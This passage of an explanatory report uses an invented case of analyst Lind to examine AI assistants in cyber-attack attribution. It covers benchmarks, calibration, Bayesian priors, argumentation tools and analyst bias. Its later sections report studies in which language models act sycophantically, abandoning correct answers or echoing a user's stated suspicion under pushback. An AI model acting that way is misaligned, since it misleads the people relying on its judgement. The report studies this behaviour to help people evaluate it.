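The types also overlap. In 2023, attackers exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program. A model blamed the group Silence because of a downloader called Truebot, although later evidence pointed only to another group, Cl0p. Meng and colleagues class this as a conflict between old and new information. The error looks just as much like a spurious correlation, since the model treated Truebot as if only one group used it.

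GPT-5 linked activity to the right attacker in 89% of cases when it could choose from a list of candidates, and to the right campaign in 71%. Such lists make the task easier. Lind had to think of the criminals herself, and a list of only Tin Lantern and Salt Ferry would have ruled them out.

In the same tests, models also judged whether a clue was a false flag. GPT-5 scored 0.68 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. If half the clues had been false flags, a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 0.67. A model this weak at detecting planted evidence is a poor choice for deciding whether the Ardenian comment is genuine.

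Meng and colleagues raised GPT-5's false-flag score to 0.77 by changing details they thought should not affect the answer, such as dates, places and industries, and favouring answers that stayed the same. This would expose a model that blamed Ardenia merely because the victim was a port. But analysts treat the choice of victim as evidence, as ESET did with the Polish energy companies, so a method that teaches a model to ignore the victim may also remove some useful evidence.

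### Whether a model's confidence means anything

A model that is wrong a third of the time could still be useful if it said which third to doubt. One common test of this is expected calibration error. The tester groups a model's answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |accuracy − confidence|

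where n is the number of answers in a group and N is the total. Suppose an assistant makes 20 attributions. It gives ten of them 90% confidence and gets six right, and gives the other ten 60% and gets five right. The gaps are 0.30 and 0.10, so the calibration error is 0.20. A perfectly calibrated assistant would score 0.

An assistant can have a calibration error of 0 without being useful. If it gave 63% confidence every time and was right in 63% of cases, Lind would learn nothing about which cases to check. Another assistant might give 95% confidence for half its cases and 31% for the rest, and be right at those rates. Its overall accuracy and calibration error would be the same, but she could concentrate on the doubtful half. The Brier score, where lower is better, would average 0.23 for the first assistant and 0.13 for the second.

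Mezzi and colleagues measured calibration only for GPT-4o. Its calibration error was 0.16 and its Brier score 0.15 when it extracted group names, compared with 0.19 and 0.22 when it recalled a group's country. Further training raised the calibration error to 0.25 for names and 0.35 for countries.

The researchers call the models overconfident, but calibration error does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. GPT-4o got 87% of group names right, so even complete certainty about every name would have produced an error of only 0.13. If the 87% and GPT-4o's calibration error of 0.16 describe the same answers, some of that error must have come from underconfidence.

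The study also measured GPT-4o's confidence by multiplying the probabilities the model assigned to successive pieces of text. This measure can differ from confidence in the attribution. A model that splits its probability between "APT28" and "Fancy Bear", two names for the same group, would appear unsure even if it gave almost no probability to any other group. Lind would more likely see a phrase such as "very likely" in a draft than one of these scores, and the study did not test whether such phrases were accurate.

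She might instead ask the same question several times and see whether the answer changed. Mezzi and colleagues asked each question ten times, on settings meant to keep the answers as similar as possible. They call the results inconsistent, but their intervals for average scores were narrow, at most 0.02 wide for extraction and 0.06 for recall. These intervals don't show how often individual answers changed, because a model could get 87 out of 100 names right twice and miss a different 13 each time.

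### Newer models

GPT-4o and the other models in these tests are now old. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on eight sets of security questions, two of which include attribution. According to *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026), in CTI-Bench models attribute incidents to attackers or malware families, and AthenaBench extends CTI-Bench with material from continually updated sources.

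Berriche and colleagues show that marking and other technical choices can greatly change models' scores and rankings. For one set of questions, the software was set to stop reading a model's answer at the first line break. Qwen3.6 began with its reasoning, so the software cut it off before it had answered, and fixing this raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. On two pairs of similar tasks from CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, the two tests put any two models in the same order only a little more than 60% of the time. The researchers attribute this largely to differences in how the tests give partial credit and treat alternative names. When they ran all eight sets in a standard way, nine of the ten models moved by at least three places in at least one ranking.

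OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may well name attackers more accurately than GPT-4o did. Lind's firm should not choose an assistant by its place in such a ranking, but could run its own test on recent cases that cannot have been in the model's training data, after removing any malware names that give away the group. The assistant would answer each case once, with a probability, and could answer "unknown". Some of the cases should be ones that the firm's analysts could not solve, to see whether the assistant names an attacker anyway.

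## How an analyst's starting beliefs change the result

An assistant that did well in such a test still wouldn't lead every analyst to the same conclusion. Two of Lind's colleagues could both reason correctly and agree on how strongly the loader points to Tin Lantern, yet disagree about whether Tin Lantern was responsible, because they began with different views about who attacks ports.

### One loader, three conclusions

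An analyst's prior is the probability she gives a hypothesis before she considers the evidence at hand. Bayes' rule tells her how far the evidence should move her, and it is simplest when she works with odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior odds are the analyst's odds after she has seen the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that evidence is under one hypothesis than under another.

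To keep the arithmetic short, we leave out the criminals and assume that either Tin Lantern or Salt Ferry broke into Varnholt. A loader like this one is four times as probable if the intruder was Tin Lantern as it is if the intruder was Salt Ferry. Three analysts accept that figure but start from different priors.

| Prior for Tin Lantern | Prior odds | Odds after the loader | Probability after the loader | After a second clue as strong |
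|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 94% |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 4 to 9 | 31% | 64% |

In the vocabulary of American intelligence reports, the same loader would lead one analyst to write "likely", another "roughly even chance" and another "unlikely".

More evidence brings the analysts' estimates closer together. After a third clue of the same strength, they would be at 98%, 94% and 88%, and few customers would care about the difference. But the clues have to be independent, and attribution cases seldom have three strong, independent clues. The loader's unusual unscrambling routine and its unusual way of storing settings would count as a single clue if the same programmer wrote both. The analyst who starts at 10% needs evidence with a combined ratio of 36 to reach 80%, and nothing else in the Varnholt file is nearly strong enough to make up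 the difference.

A prior is not a bias. If Tin Lantern had carried out six of the last 30 port intrusions that Lind's firm examined, 20% would be a sensible place to start, and an analyst who ignored that record would be making a well-known mistake called base-rate neglect. An analyst who has followed Ardenia's navy for ten years may have good reasons to start higher. Trouble comes when the prior rests on nothing better than last month's headlines, or when nobody can see what it was. Lind could make hers visible:

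> The loader is about four times as likely to appear if Tin Lantern was responsible as if Salt Ferry was. We started with a 20% chance that it was Tin Lantern, based on the group's share of earlier port intrusions, and now put that chance at about 50%.

A reader with other information could then replace her starting estimate of 20% with their own. The national agency, which has an intercept, might start at 90% and end at 97%.

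### When the reading of the evidence is at fault

Confirmation bias distorts the other half of the formula, the likelihood ratios. An analyst who already favours Tin Lantern should still read each clue as a neutral colleague would. If the working hours, the Ardenian comment and the theft of the manifests each fit both groups equally well, each has a ratio of 1 and should change nothing. But if she gives each a ratio of 2 in favour of Tin Lantern, she will multiply her odds by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and her confidence that Tin Lantern was responsible will rise from 50% to 89%.

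The same bias can lead an analyst to dismiss evidence against her conclusion. According to page 31, somebody offered the loader's source code for sale, so Salt Ferry could have bought it. That might cut the loader's ratio from 4 to 1.5. An analyst who began at 50% and had reached 80% should then fall back to 60%. But if she decides that the advertisement was probably a hoax because she is sure that Tin Lantern was responsible, she will stay at 80%.

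The analyst could also read every clue fairly and still go wrong because of which clues she looks for. If she searches the forty old reports only for the words "Tin Lantern", she may find a dozen real similarities and never see the advertisement.

A final estimate of 80% could come from a high prior and a fair reading of the evidence, or from a low prior and a biased reading. A manager who sees only the estimate can't tell which. An analyst with a poor prior needs better information about past cases, while one who misreads evidence needs somebody to check her reading.

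### How a prior gets into a tool

The most powerful prior that a tool can contain without anyone entering it is the list of suspects. Leaving a group off the list gives it a probability of zero, and zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. *High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience* (2026) addresses this problem for malware samples. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each known group to decide only whether a sample belongs to that group, then ranked and combined the classifiers. If none accepts the sample, it stays unclassified. To test what happens when the true author is missing, they treated one group at a time as unknown and removed all its samples from the training data. Lind's assistant needs a similar "none of these" option.

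Even with a complete list of suspects, a tool builds in a prior if it treats every entry as equally likely. If the list is Tin Lantern, Salt Ferry and "criminals", the criminals start with a third of the probability. If an analyst splits them into "a gang that bought the loader" and "a gang that stole it", their combined share rises to half. Listing Tin Lantern under two vendors' names instead would raise its share from a third to a half.

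An analyst's belief can also enter through the wording of the prompt. "Explain why Tin Lantern broke into Varnholt" leaves the model little room to disagree, unlike "Who broke into Varnholt?" Language models tend to favour a view the user has stated, which researchers call sycophancy, so a milder version such as "I suspect Tin Lantern" may also influence the answer.

Bayes' rule can show how much of this leaning is reasonable. If the assistant answers 50% to a neutral prompt and 75% once Lind has mentioned her suspicion, its odds have risen from 1:1 to 3:1, so it has treated her remark as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. That would be fair if she were three times as likely to voice the suspicion when Tin Lantern is guilty as when it isn't, perhaps because she knows something that isn't in the file. If her suspicion comes from the same forty reports, it should hardly change the assistant's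 answer, and she would be wrong to take the 75% as a second opinion.

An analyst's firm could measure this effect in an afternoon by giving the assistant the same case file with three different prompts: a neutral one, one that says "I suspect Tin Lantern" and one that says "I suspect Salt Ferry". It would need to run each prompt several times because answers also vary by chance. If the two suspicions shift the answer in opposite directions, analysts should keep their views out of the prompt until the assistant has answered.

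An analyst's earlier questions can also affect the result. When Rani and Shukla's AURA rewrites a question, it can add a group's name from an earlier one. If Lind had asked AURA about Tin Lantern in the morning, it could turn a vague afternoon question into one about Tin Lantern and retrieve passages about that group. AURA's answers also draw on what earlier reports say about a group. In the case of phishing against Indian targets, it named Pakistan because APT36 is "consistently associated" with Pakistan-based interests, which is a reasonable prior but not a finding from the new intrusion.

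Some software also recommends what evidence to collect next. *Value of Information for Argumentation based Intelligence Analysis* (2021) warns that a badly chosen rule for valuing evidence can reinforce the hypotheses that already look most likely, and calls for a rule that values evidence against a hypothesis as well as evidence for it. For example, a rule that rewarded certainty might keep recommending that Lind look for more links between the intruder and Tin Lantern, since those would raise her estimate from 80% to 85%. Searching for evidence that the loader was sold is more useful, because it could lower her estimate to 60%.

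### Weights that decide the answer

The last place to look for a prior is in the weights that a tool gives to different kinds of evidence. *A Modular Approach to Automatic Cyber Threat Attribution using Opinion Pools* (2024) describes a system made of separate modules, each of which gives a probability for every suspect. The system then has to pool these opinions. A linear pool takes a weighted average:

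P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂

A logarithmic pool multiplies the probabilities, using the weights as powers, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P ∝ p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂

Suppose a module for malware code gives Tin Lantern a 90% probability and a module for choice of victim gives it 30%, with Salt Ferry as the only other suspect. With equal weights, the linear pool gives Tin Lantern 60% and the logarithmic pool gives it 66%. If the designer trusts the code module more and gives it a weight of 0.8, the linear pool gives Tin Lantern 78%. If the designer trusts the victim module more and reverses the weights, the linear pool gives Tin Lantern 42% on the same evidence, and the system names Salt Ferry.

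The choice of pool matters most when a module rules out a suspect. In a logarithmic pool, a 0% from one module eliminates the suspect regardless of the other modules' results, while in a linear pool it only lowers the suspect's probability. The system's "Pairing Aggregator" applies the two pools in sequence. In the researchers' experiment, splitting the work into modules did not reduce performance and sometimes improved it, and the combined pool could be more precise than either pool alone. These results support the design, but a firm that adopted it would still have to decide how much to trust code as evidence, since criminals may have sold it.

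### InCA: arguments with probabilities attached

If tools are bound to contain judgements like these, designers can at least make analysts write them down. *An Argumentation-Based Framework to Address the Attribution Problem in Cyber-Warfare* (Shakarian, Simari and colleagues, 2014) proposed a system called InCA (Intelligent Cyber Attribution) that separates facts from an analyst's interpretation of them.

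InCA has two parts. An "environmental model" holds statements that an analyst can give a probability, such as "the malware was compiled on a system using English". An "analytical model" holds the conclusions she might draw, such as "the malware was compiled in an English-speaking country". The environmental model has to be consistent, but the analytical model can hold arguments that contradict each other, each with a note of the facts it depends on.

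The paper's worked example involves an invented country, Baja, and asks whether it is capable of a particular cyber operation. One argument says yes, because Baja invests in scientific education. This argument applies if Baja has at least two leading universities in science, mathematics and engineering, or a government cyber-security laboratory. The opposing argument says no, because Baja lacks experience, and it applies if Baja has had a cyber-warfare capability for five years or less. The calculation uses these ranges:

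- universities: 80–100%
- laboratory: 70–90%
- five years or less: 10–30%

Three statements that can each be true or false give eight possible "worlds". In some worlds, only the argument for capability applies, so it succeeds. In others, the opposing argument also applies and neither defeats the other, so the question stays open. InCA's lower bound is the smallest total probability that the first kind of world could have. The probability that Baja has universities or a laboratory is at least 80%, but up to 30 percentage points of that could fall in worlds where Baja is also inexperienced, which leaves 50%. The upper bound also counts the undecided worlds and is the largest total the ranges allow, which is 100%. InCA therefore reports 0.75 ± 0.25.

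A range that wide is useful because it shows the analyst that her evidence is consistent with anything from an even chance to certainty. The range is also sensitive to small changes in what she enters. Elsewhere the paper gives 70–90% for the universities, and those figures would lower the bottom of the range to 40%.

InCA gives priority to the more specific of two arguments. In the textbook example, Tweety is a bird, which suggests that it flies, but the more specific fact that it is a penguin means that it doesn't. Shakarian and colleagues apply the idea to Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment. The security firm Symantec first thought that one of its routines was incomplete and would not work. Ralph Langner, an expert on industrial control systems, argued that the code would run if something generated a missing block of data, and an older sample later proved him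 right. In worlds where both arguments hold, InCA would probably give priority to Langner's because it uses more of the available information.

An analyst gives InCA a set of suspects, an operation and the evidence, and it returns the most probable suspect. Lind would therefore have to choose the suspects herself. InCA could account for a Torvian false flag only if she thought of one and added a rule such as "a group that wants to frame Ardenia may write comments in Ardenian". Her beliefs would shape the answer as much as before, but if she left the rule out, a colleague could open the file and see that it was missing.

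Shakarian and colleagues had not tested InCA on real cases and were still building it when they published. The number of worlds could be a problem because it doubles with every statement. Thirty statements can produce more than a billion worlds, though rules that exclude impossible combinations reduce the number.

### ABR: rules that ask for missing evidence

Karafili, Wang and Lupu (2019), in *An Argumentation-Based Reasoner to Assist Digital Investigation and Attribution of Cyber-Attacks*, took a similar idea as far as a working prototype. Their argumentation-based reasoner, ABR, contains about 200 rules that they drew by hand from public reports on attacks such as WannaCry. The rules form three layers. Technical rules deal with traces, operational rules with motive and capability, and strategic rules with who was responsible. One chain runs like this:

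1. An attack that uses previously unknown software flaws needs a lot of resources.
2. A country that has such resources is capable of the attack.
3. A country with both the capability and a motive is a possible culprit.

When two rules conflict, ABR uses a preference to choose between them. For example, one rule makes a group a possible culprit if it claims responsibility for an attack, and another clears the group if it lacks the capability to carry out the attack. When both apply, ABR prefers the second.

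ABR can keep reasoning when evidence is missing. One of its rules for an economic motive requires that the attacker aimed at a specific target. If nobody has entered a second victim, ABR can assume that the attack had a specific target and list that assumption as something to check. Karafili and colleagues gave ABR evidence about Conficker, a worm whose first version avoided computers with Ukrainian keyboards. ABR reached no conclusion but suggested looking for people who worked in Ukraine or had interests there. ABR provides only an initial list of such gaps, partly to keep the computation manageable.

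Lind would benefit most from ABR's rule about similar malware. ABR links a new program to a known group only if someone has entered that neither the new program nor the old one was for sale on the black market. ABR can't check this itself, so an analyst who had missed page 31 could still enter that the loader was never sold, but she would at least have had to ask whether it was.

ABR's priors are in its background knowledge, which includes lists of countries on good and poor terms with each other. For these lists, the researchers used a YouGov survey and a map based on which countries Americans consider friends and enemies. Under one rule, two countries on good terms have no motive to attack each other. This makes a moderate prior absolute, even though friendly governments do spy on each other. ABR also classes Iran as a cyber "superpower" because the source for its list of superpowers calls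 Iran a "notable player".

The effect appears in ABR's test on the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, which the US government blamed on North Korea. ABR listed three possible culprits: North Korea, Iran, and a group that had claimed responsibility. It included Iran because of the country's poor relations with the United States. Karafili and colleagues present this unexpected result as a new lead for investigators to consider. That's fair if an analyst reads it as a suggestion, but nothing in the malware suggested Iranian involvement, and the same reasoning would make Iran a suspect in almost any sophisticated attack on an American company.

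ABR again named Iran as the source of a wave of attacks that slowed or blocked American banks' websites in 2012. It based this on the great skill the attack needed, Iran's resources, and the sanctions the United States had imposed a few months earlier. One published attribution also named Iran, and another named a group of hackers. When the researchers entered a claim of responsibility by a leader of the al-Qassam Cyber Fighters, ABR added that group to its answer. For Stuxnet, it named the United States and Israel, and would have named any other country for which it could find a motive and enough resources.

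Karafili and colleagues say that when they gave ABR most of the evidence, its results either matched the public analyses or included the culprit those analyses named among several. They give no accuracy figure, and they chose famous cases. They also say that nobody had checked whether ABR's rules were correct. Because ABR can list several culprits without probabilities, an analyst must again use her own priors to decide, for example, whether to spend a day investigating Iran. Karafili and colleagues suggest adding probabilities in future.

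### AMBARGO and evidence that overlaps

Weighted averages and chains of rules both work poorly when the value of one clue depends on another. Two reports that tie a server to Salt Ferry are worth little more than one if the second was copied from the first. A custom loader may prove little on its own but a lot if the intruder also used it the way Tin Lantern does. Bjurling and Raza's AMBARGO (2024) handles ambiguous evidence with the Choquet integral, a kind of average that gives a weight to every combination of clues as well as to each clue.

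For a list of scores in increasing order, x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₙ, with x₀ = 0, the formula is

C = Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁) × μ(Aᵢ)

where Aᵢ is the set of clues that score at least xᵢ, and μ(Aᵢ) is the weight of that set. All the clues together have a weight of 1.

In an invented illustration, the loader supports Tin Lantern with a score of 0.9 and the intruder's working methods support it with 0.6. The analyst gives the loader alone a weight of 0.3, because she knows that attackers sell code. Both clues agree up to 0.6, and only the loader goes beyond that, so

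C = 0.6 × 1 + (0.9 − 0.6) × 0.3 = 0.69

A plain average would give 0.75. The Choquet score is lower because the extra support comes from a clue that the analyst doesn't trust by itself. If she raised that clue's weight to 0.5, both methods would give 0.75, and at 0.8 the Choquet score would be 0.84.

The weights of single clues don't have to add up to 1. If either of two copied reports is nearly as good as both together, each can have a weight of 0.9. Two clues that mean little without each other can have weights of 0.2 each. An analyst can therefore admit that she doesn't know how to divide her confidence between two sources, whereas an ordinary average would force her to divide it.

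This requires the analyst to make many more judgements as the number of clues grows. She has to set a weight for every combination of clues except none and all, whose weights are fixed. That means two weights for two clues and 1,022 for ten. Nobody will think carefully about that many, so a firm would have to set most of them by a simpler rule, which would reflect its analysts' beliefs about which evidence to trust. A score of 0.69 is also not a 69% probability, and the firm would have to test the score's calibration before treating it as one.

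### Whether ACH helps

Analysts can also write down their reasoning without special software. The best-known method is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which uses a table to find the hypothesis that the evidence contradicts least. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, invented it to stop analysts from settling on whichever hypothesis had the most support.

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) does not account for how likely each hypothesis was before the evidence was considered. If the evidence contradicts Tin Lantern and Salt Ferry equally often, ACH ranks them as tied, even if one was initially nine times as likely as the other.

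Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, most of them fairly new to the job. They randomly assigned half to a half-day of ACH training. All 50 then had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. The analysts learned each tribe's size, which gave them their priors, and how common each of 12 characteristics was in each tribe. The right answer was the Conda tribe, which had a probability of 46% under Bayes' rule.

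| | ACH group | Untrained group |
|---|---|---|
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered how well each clue separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Added up only supporting evidence | 1 of 25 | 4 of 20 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The totals are smaller where the researchers couldn't judge an analyst's working. ACH made analysts think harder about which clues were informative, as intended. But it also seems to have led them to ignore the priors, which mattered a great deal in this task. The Acanda made up 5% of the population and the Conda 30%. Someone who read all 12 clues perfectly but ignored those figures would have thought the man about equally likely to be Acanda or Conda. With the priors included, Conda was almost six times as likely.

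The two groups were about equally accurate, at 36% and 33%, and guessing would have given 25%. The study had so few participants that ACH could still have raised or lowered accuracy by roughly 25 percentage points. Most of the trained analysts didn't follow the method. Only five relied on contradictions alone, and most added up evidence on both sides, which Dhami and colleagues consider the better strategy because it discards less information.

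*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* notes that ACH doesn't make probabilities explicit, so it can't show when an analyst's probabilities for three suspects add up to more than 100%. The paper also reports that Whitesmith (2019) found no reduction from ACH in confirmation bias or in the undue influence of evidence that comes early or late in a file. People in Whitesmith's experiment judged the credibility of information mainly by whether somebody might be lying, which anyone investigating a possible false flag also has to consider.

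Simple arithmetic improved accuracy more. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* analyses the probabilities that the same 50 analysts gave after the tribe task. It found that the average error fell by 61% when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then combined them across analysts. A firm could do this in a spreadsheet. For the three analysts who looked at the loader, the average would be about 54%, which at least depends less on which of them was on duty. However, averaging can't remove a prior that all the analysts share, and everyone in the experiment was given correct priors.

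Even the layout of the table may matter. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, gave 161 staff and students at a British university the same evidence in different forms. People who saw hypotheses in rows and evidence in columns were less likely to show confirmation bias. ACH puts hypotheses in columns, and people who saw that layout showed no such benefit. A row lets the reader consider one suspect at a time, which may be easier. The participants were mostly about 20 years old and chose between only two hypotheses, but swapping rows and columns takes no extra work, so Lind might as well try it.

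In *LLM SATs FTW* (2025), Roberts, who teaches cyber security at Utah State University, presents a prototype that uses a language model for the whole analysis. It prompts the model for hypotheses about a question, then for evidence on each, and then for scores. Roberts tried it on the question of who was behind the XZ backdoor, malicious code hidden in a widely used compression program. The slides give no measure of accuracy, and Roberts intends a person to review the results.

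Software should be good at scoring evidence consistently, which people did badly when they used ACH. In the tribe experiment, only five of the 34 analysts whose scoring the researchers could check applied their own rule consistently. Four of those five chose the right tribe, compared with nine of the other 29. Five people are too few to prove that consistency improves accuracy, but a program that applies one rule to every clue would at least remove this source of error. It wouldn't supply the missing priors. And when one model writes the hypotheses, finds the evidence and does the scoring, it will never score a suspect that it overlooked at the start.

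### How biased are analysts, and does training help?

Some evidence suggests that many analysts don't have a serious problem with confirmation bias, although the case for ACH depends on their having one. In a second experiment, Dhami and colleagues found that most of the 62 Dutch military analysts they tested showed no confirmation bias on their tasks and took proper account of how credible the evidence was.

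In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested 71 analysts who estimate the risks of floods, pandemics and wars for a European government. This was more than half of such analysts in the country. They also tested 118 students on master's courses related to risk. The questions measured whether people tested an idea by looking for evidence to confirm it rather than refute it. Analysts showed less bias than students, including on questions unrelated to their work. The researchers had expected an advantage only within the analysts' own field.

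Both groups then had about 40 minutes of training. They heard an explanation of common biases and worked through a business case based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Afterwards both groups showed less confirmation bias, and the students did not improve significantly more than the analysts.

The study had no group that took both tests without the training, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from practice with the questions. The second test also came soon after the training, so it didn't measure whether the gain lasted. In an earlier experiment that Dhami, Belton and Mandel describe, though, a single session with an instructive video game reduced bias for at least two months. Even after training, the risk analysts' average score stayed above 0.35 on a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 means a biased answer to every question.

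Participants in both groups also believed they were less biased than the average person, and those who believed it most strongly were no less biased than the rest. Lind's manager can therefore learn very little about her bias from how fair she thinks she is, and it would be more useful to check how she reads the evidence.

### Testing priors in attribution

None of these experiments involved a cyberattack, and nobody seems to have published one that varies analysts' starting beliefs about an intrusion and measures how their attributions change. The closest is a small study by Convertino and colleagues, which Dhami, Belton and Mandel summarise. It had only nine teams, each made up of three students. Confirmation bias was stronger in teams whose members began with similar beliefs than in teams whose members disagreed. If that holds for attribution, Lind's firm should ask someone who doubts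 the Ardenian theory to join her on the case.

To test the effect of starting beliefs, researchers could stage an intrusion, so that they knew the culprit, and give forty analysts the same file. Half would read that Tin Lantern had carried out 50% of recent attacks on ports, and the other half would read 10%. All the analysts would estimate how much more likely each clue would be if one suspect were responsible rather than another, then give a final probability.

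If the analysts follow Bayes' rule, the two halves will end with different probabilities but give the clues similar likelihood ratios. If those who expected Tin Lantern also rate the working hours and the Ardenian comment as stronger evidence than the other half does, their starting belief has distorted their reading. The researchers could then repeat the test with an assistant to see whether it corrects the distortion or adds to it. Half the analysts would state their suspicion in the prompt, and the rest would have theirs hidden from the assistant.

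## How analyst corrections and past attributions feed back into later ones

Hiding Lind's suspicion from the assistant protects only its first answer, because her reaction to that answer can shape the next one. If her firm saves or publishes her conclusion, it may also shape answers given to people who have never heard of her.

| Route | What comes back | Whom it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Correction in a conversation | "No, it was Salt Ferry" | Lind, until she closes the conversation |
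| Stored conclusion | An earlier answer that the assistant retrieves | Anyone who shares the assistant's memory |
| Retraining or re-weighting | Lind's corrections, used as examples of right answers | Everyone who uses the tool |
| Published attribution | Her report, in other firms' libraries | Analysts and tools across the industry |

Lind can close a conversation in a second, but she can't recall a report that dozens of firms have copied.

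### Counting the same loader twice

Suppose again that Tin Lantern and Salt Ferry are the only suspects. Lind starts at even odds. The loader has a likelihood ratio of 4, so her odds become 4 to 1 for Tin Lantern, a probability of 80%. She saves that conclusion in her firm's system.

A month later a colleague reopens the case. The assistant retrieves both the analysis of the loader and Lind's conclusion, and treats the conclusion as a second, independent clue with a likelihood ratio of 4:

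1 × 4 × 4 = 16

The odds are now 16 to 1, or 94%, although nobody has learned anything new about the intrusion. If the colleague saves that figure too, a third analyst's assistant could count the loader, Lind's 4 to 1 and the colleague's 16 to 1 as separate evidence. The result would be 256 to 1, or 99.6%, even though all three are based on the same piece of code.

Once the colleague has counted the loader as evidence, Lind's conclusion should have a likelihood ratio of 1 and not change the colleague's assessment. It should carry weight only for any evidence she used that the colleague lacked.

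A saved conclusion can also make evidence look weaker than it is. An analyst who started at 20% would have saved "50%", and a colleague who found only that figure might think the loader was worthless as evidence. A firm that wants to reuse such work should therefore save the ratio of 4 as well as the conclusion.

### When the analyst says the answer is wrong

Suppose Lind objects when the assistant names Tin Lantern. Ideally, the assistant would check its work and change its answer only if it found a mistake. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) measured how often four small open models did this by asking them multiple-choice questions and then giving the same challenge, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Lee counted the right answers they dropped and the wrong ones they corrected.

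| Model and questions | Longest reply allowed | Right at first | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers repaired | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 96 tokens | 66% | 8% | 12% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 1,024 tokens | 66% | 14% | 43% | +5.7 points |
| OLMo-2 7B, school science | 1,024 tokens | 77% | 13% | 37% | −1.2 points |

Tokens are words or parts of words, so 96 tokens are roughly 70 English words. Of the three changes in accuracy, only the 5.7-point gain was too large to put down to chance. Qwen3-4B corrected many more of its mistakes when it had room to reason, so limiting an assistant to two-sentence replies may make it look less responsive to correction than it is.

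Whether a challenge helps overall also depends on how often the first answer is right. If a model repairs a share c of its wrong answers and drops a share k of its right ones, a challenge raises accuracy only when the first answers are right less often than

c / (c + k)

For Qwen3-4B with long replies, the break-even accuracy is 0.432 / (0.432 + 0.136), or 76%. If an attribution assistant reacted the same way and was right 63% of the time, as AURA was in its test, challenging every answer would raise its accuracy by about seven points, but if it was right 89% of the time, its accuracy would fall by about the same amount. Lind's firm seldom learns who carried out an attack, so it would struggle to tell which case applied to its assistant.

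The assistant's confidence would be only a partial guide. Qwen3-4B abandoned 11% of the correct answers it had given a probability of at least 90%.

Lind is more likely to say "It was Salt Ferry" than to ask "Are you sure?" In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared objections that name an alternative with objections that give no reason, using 13 versions of open models. Base models, trained only to predict text, largely kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason. Every version with further training, of the kind developers use to make assistants, dropped its answers more often. When the objection named an alternative, most of these further-trained versions gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones.

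That makes the assistant's agreement almost useless as evidence. If it would switch to Salt Ferry just as readily whether the case against Tin Lantern was strong or weak, Lind can infer from the switch only that she objected.

Long conversations seem to make this worse. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that several rounds of wrong opinions overturned more answers than a single round did in all three models tested, even though the researchers had first checked that the models knew the answers. *FIGS* (2026), which tested eight models, found that 94% of the sycophantic failures it identified came after the first reply. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) reported that sycophancy rates over several turns also varied by model, from 27% to 96% on the same set of questions about pathology images.

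Telling the assistant to stand firm has had mixed results. Lee told Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, which had no measurable effect, though replies in that test were limited to 96 tokens. In *FIGS*, an instruction to be factual reduced sycophancy in all eight models, but it also made most of them less likely to agree with the user when the user was right. An assistant with that fault might reject Lind's correction when she was right about page 31.

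None of these experiments involved attribution, and the challenges in Lee's experiment gave the model no new evidence. Lind can do better by giving the assistant the evidence behind her objection and leaving out the name. She could add the remark about the sale of the loader to the file, open a new conversation, and ask again who was responsible. If the answer changed, she would at least know that her opinion was not the cause.

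### An old answer in the assistant's memory

A new conversation helps only if the assistant starts without its old conclusions. AURA has a memory meant to carry them forward. After each answer, it updates the memory like this:

M′ = f(M, Q′, E, A, J)

M is the existing memory, Q′ is AURA's rewrite of the question, E is the extracted evidence, A is the attacker AURA named, and J is the justification. Rani and Shukla added the memory so that analysts could ask follow-up questions without repeating themselves.

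AURA also uses this memory to fill in group names when it rewrites a question, so one wrong answer can misdirect the next search. Suppose it wrongly names Tin Lantern, and Lind then asks whether "this group" has rented servers before. AURA finds passages about Tin Lantern renting servers, since most groups do. Lind reads an accurate, confidently worded answer with several sources and becomes more convinced that the original attribution was right.

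In Rani and Shukla's equations, the agent that names the attacker receives the rewritten question, the evidence and the passages from the search, but does not receive the memory directly. An old conclusion can therefore influence a new one through the wording of the question without appearing in the list of evidence. Lind would notice this only by reading the rewritten question.

The formula also has no item for whether anybody checked the answer. A guess that Lind rejected could be stored in the same form as a conclusion that a court later confirmed. Rani and Shukla describe the memory as an aid within one session, when an analyst may still remember which answers she doubted. A firm that kept the memory for months, or shared it among its staff, would lose that safeguard.

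Rani and Shukla say that the memory helps make AURA suitable for analysts' work, but they did not compare its accuracy with and without the memory. A firm could easily do this by asking the same follow-up questions after planting a right answer, a wrong answer or no answer in the memory, and counting how often the next attribution changed.

### Learning from corrections

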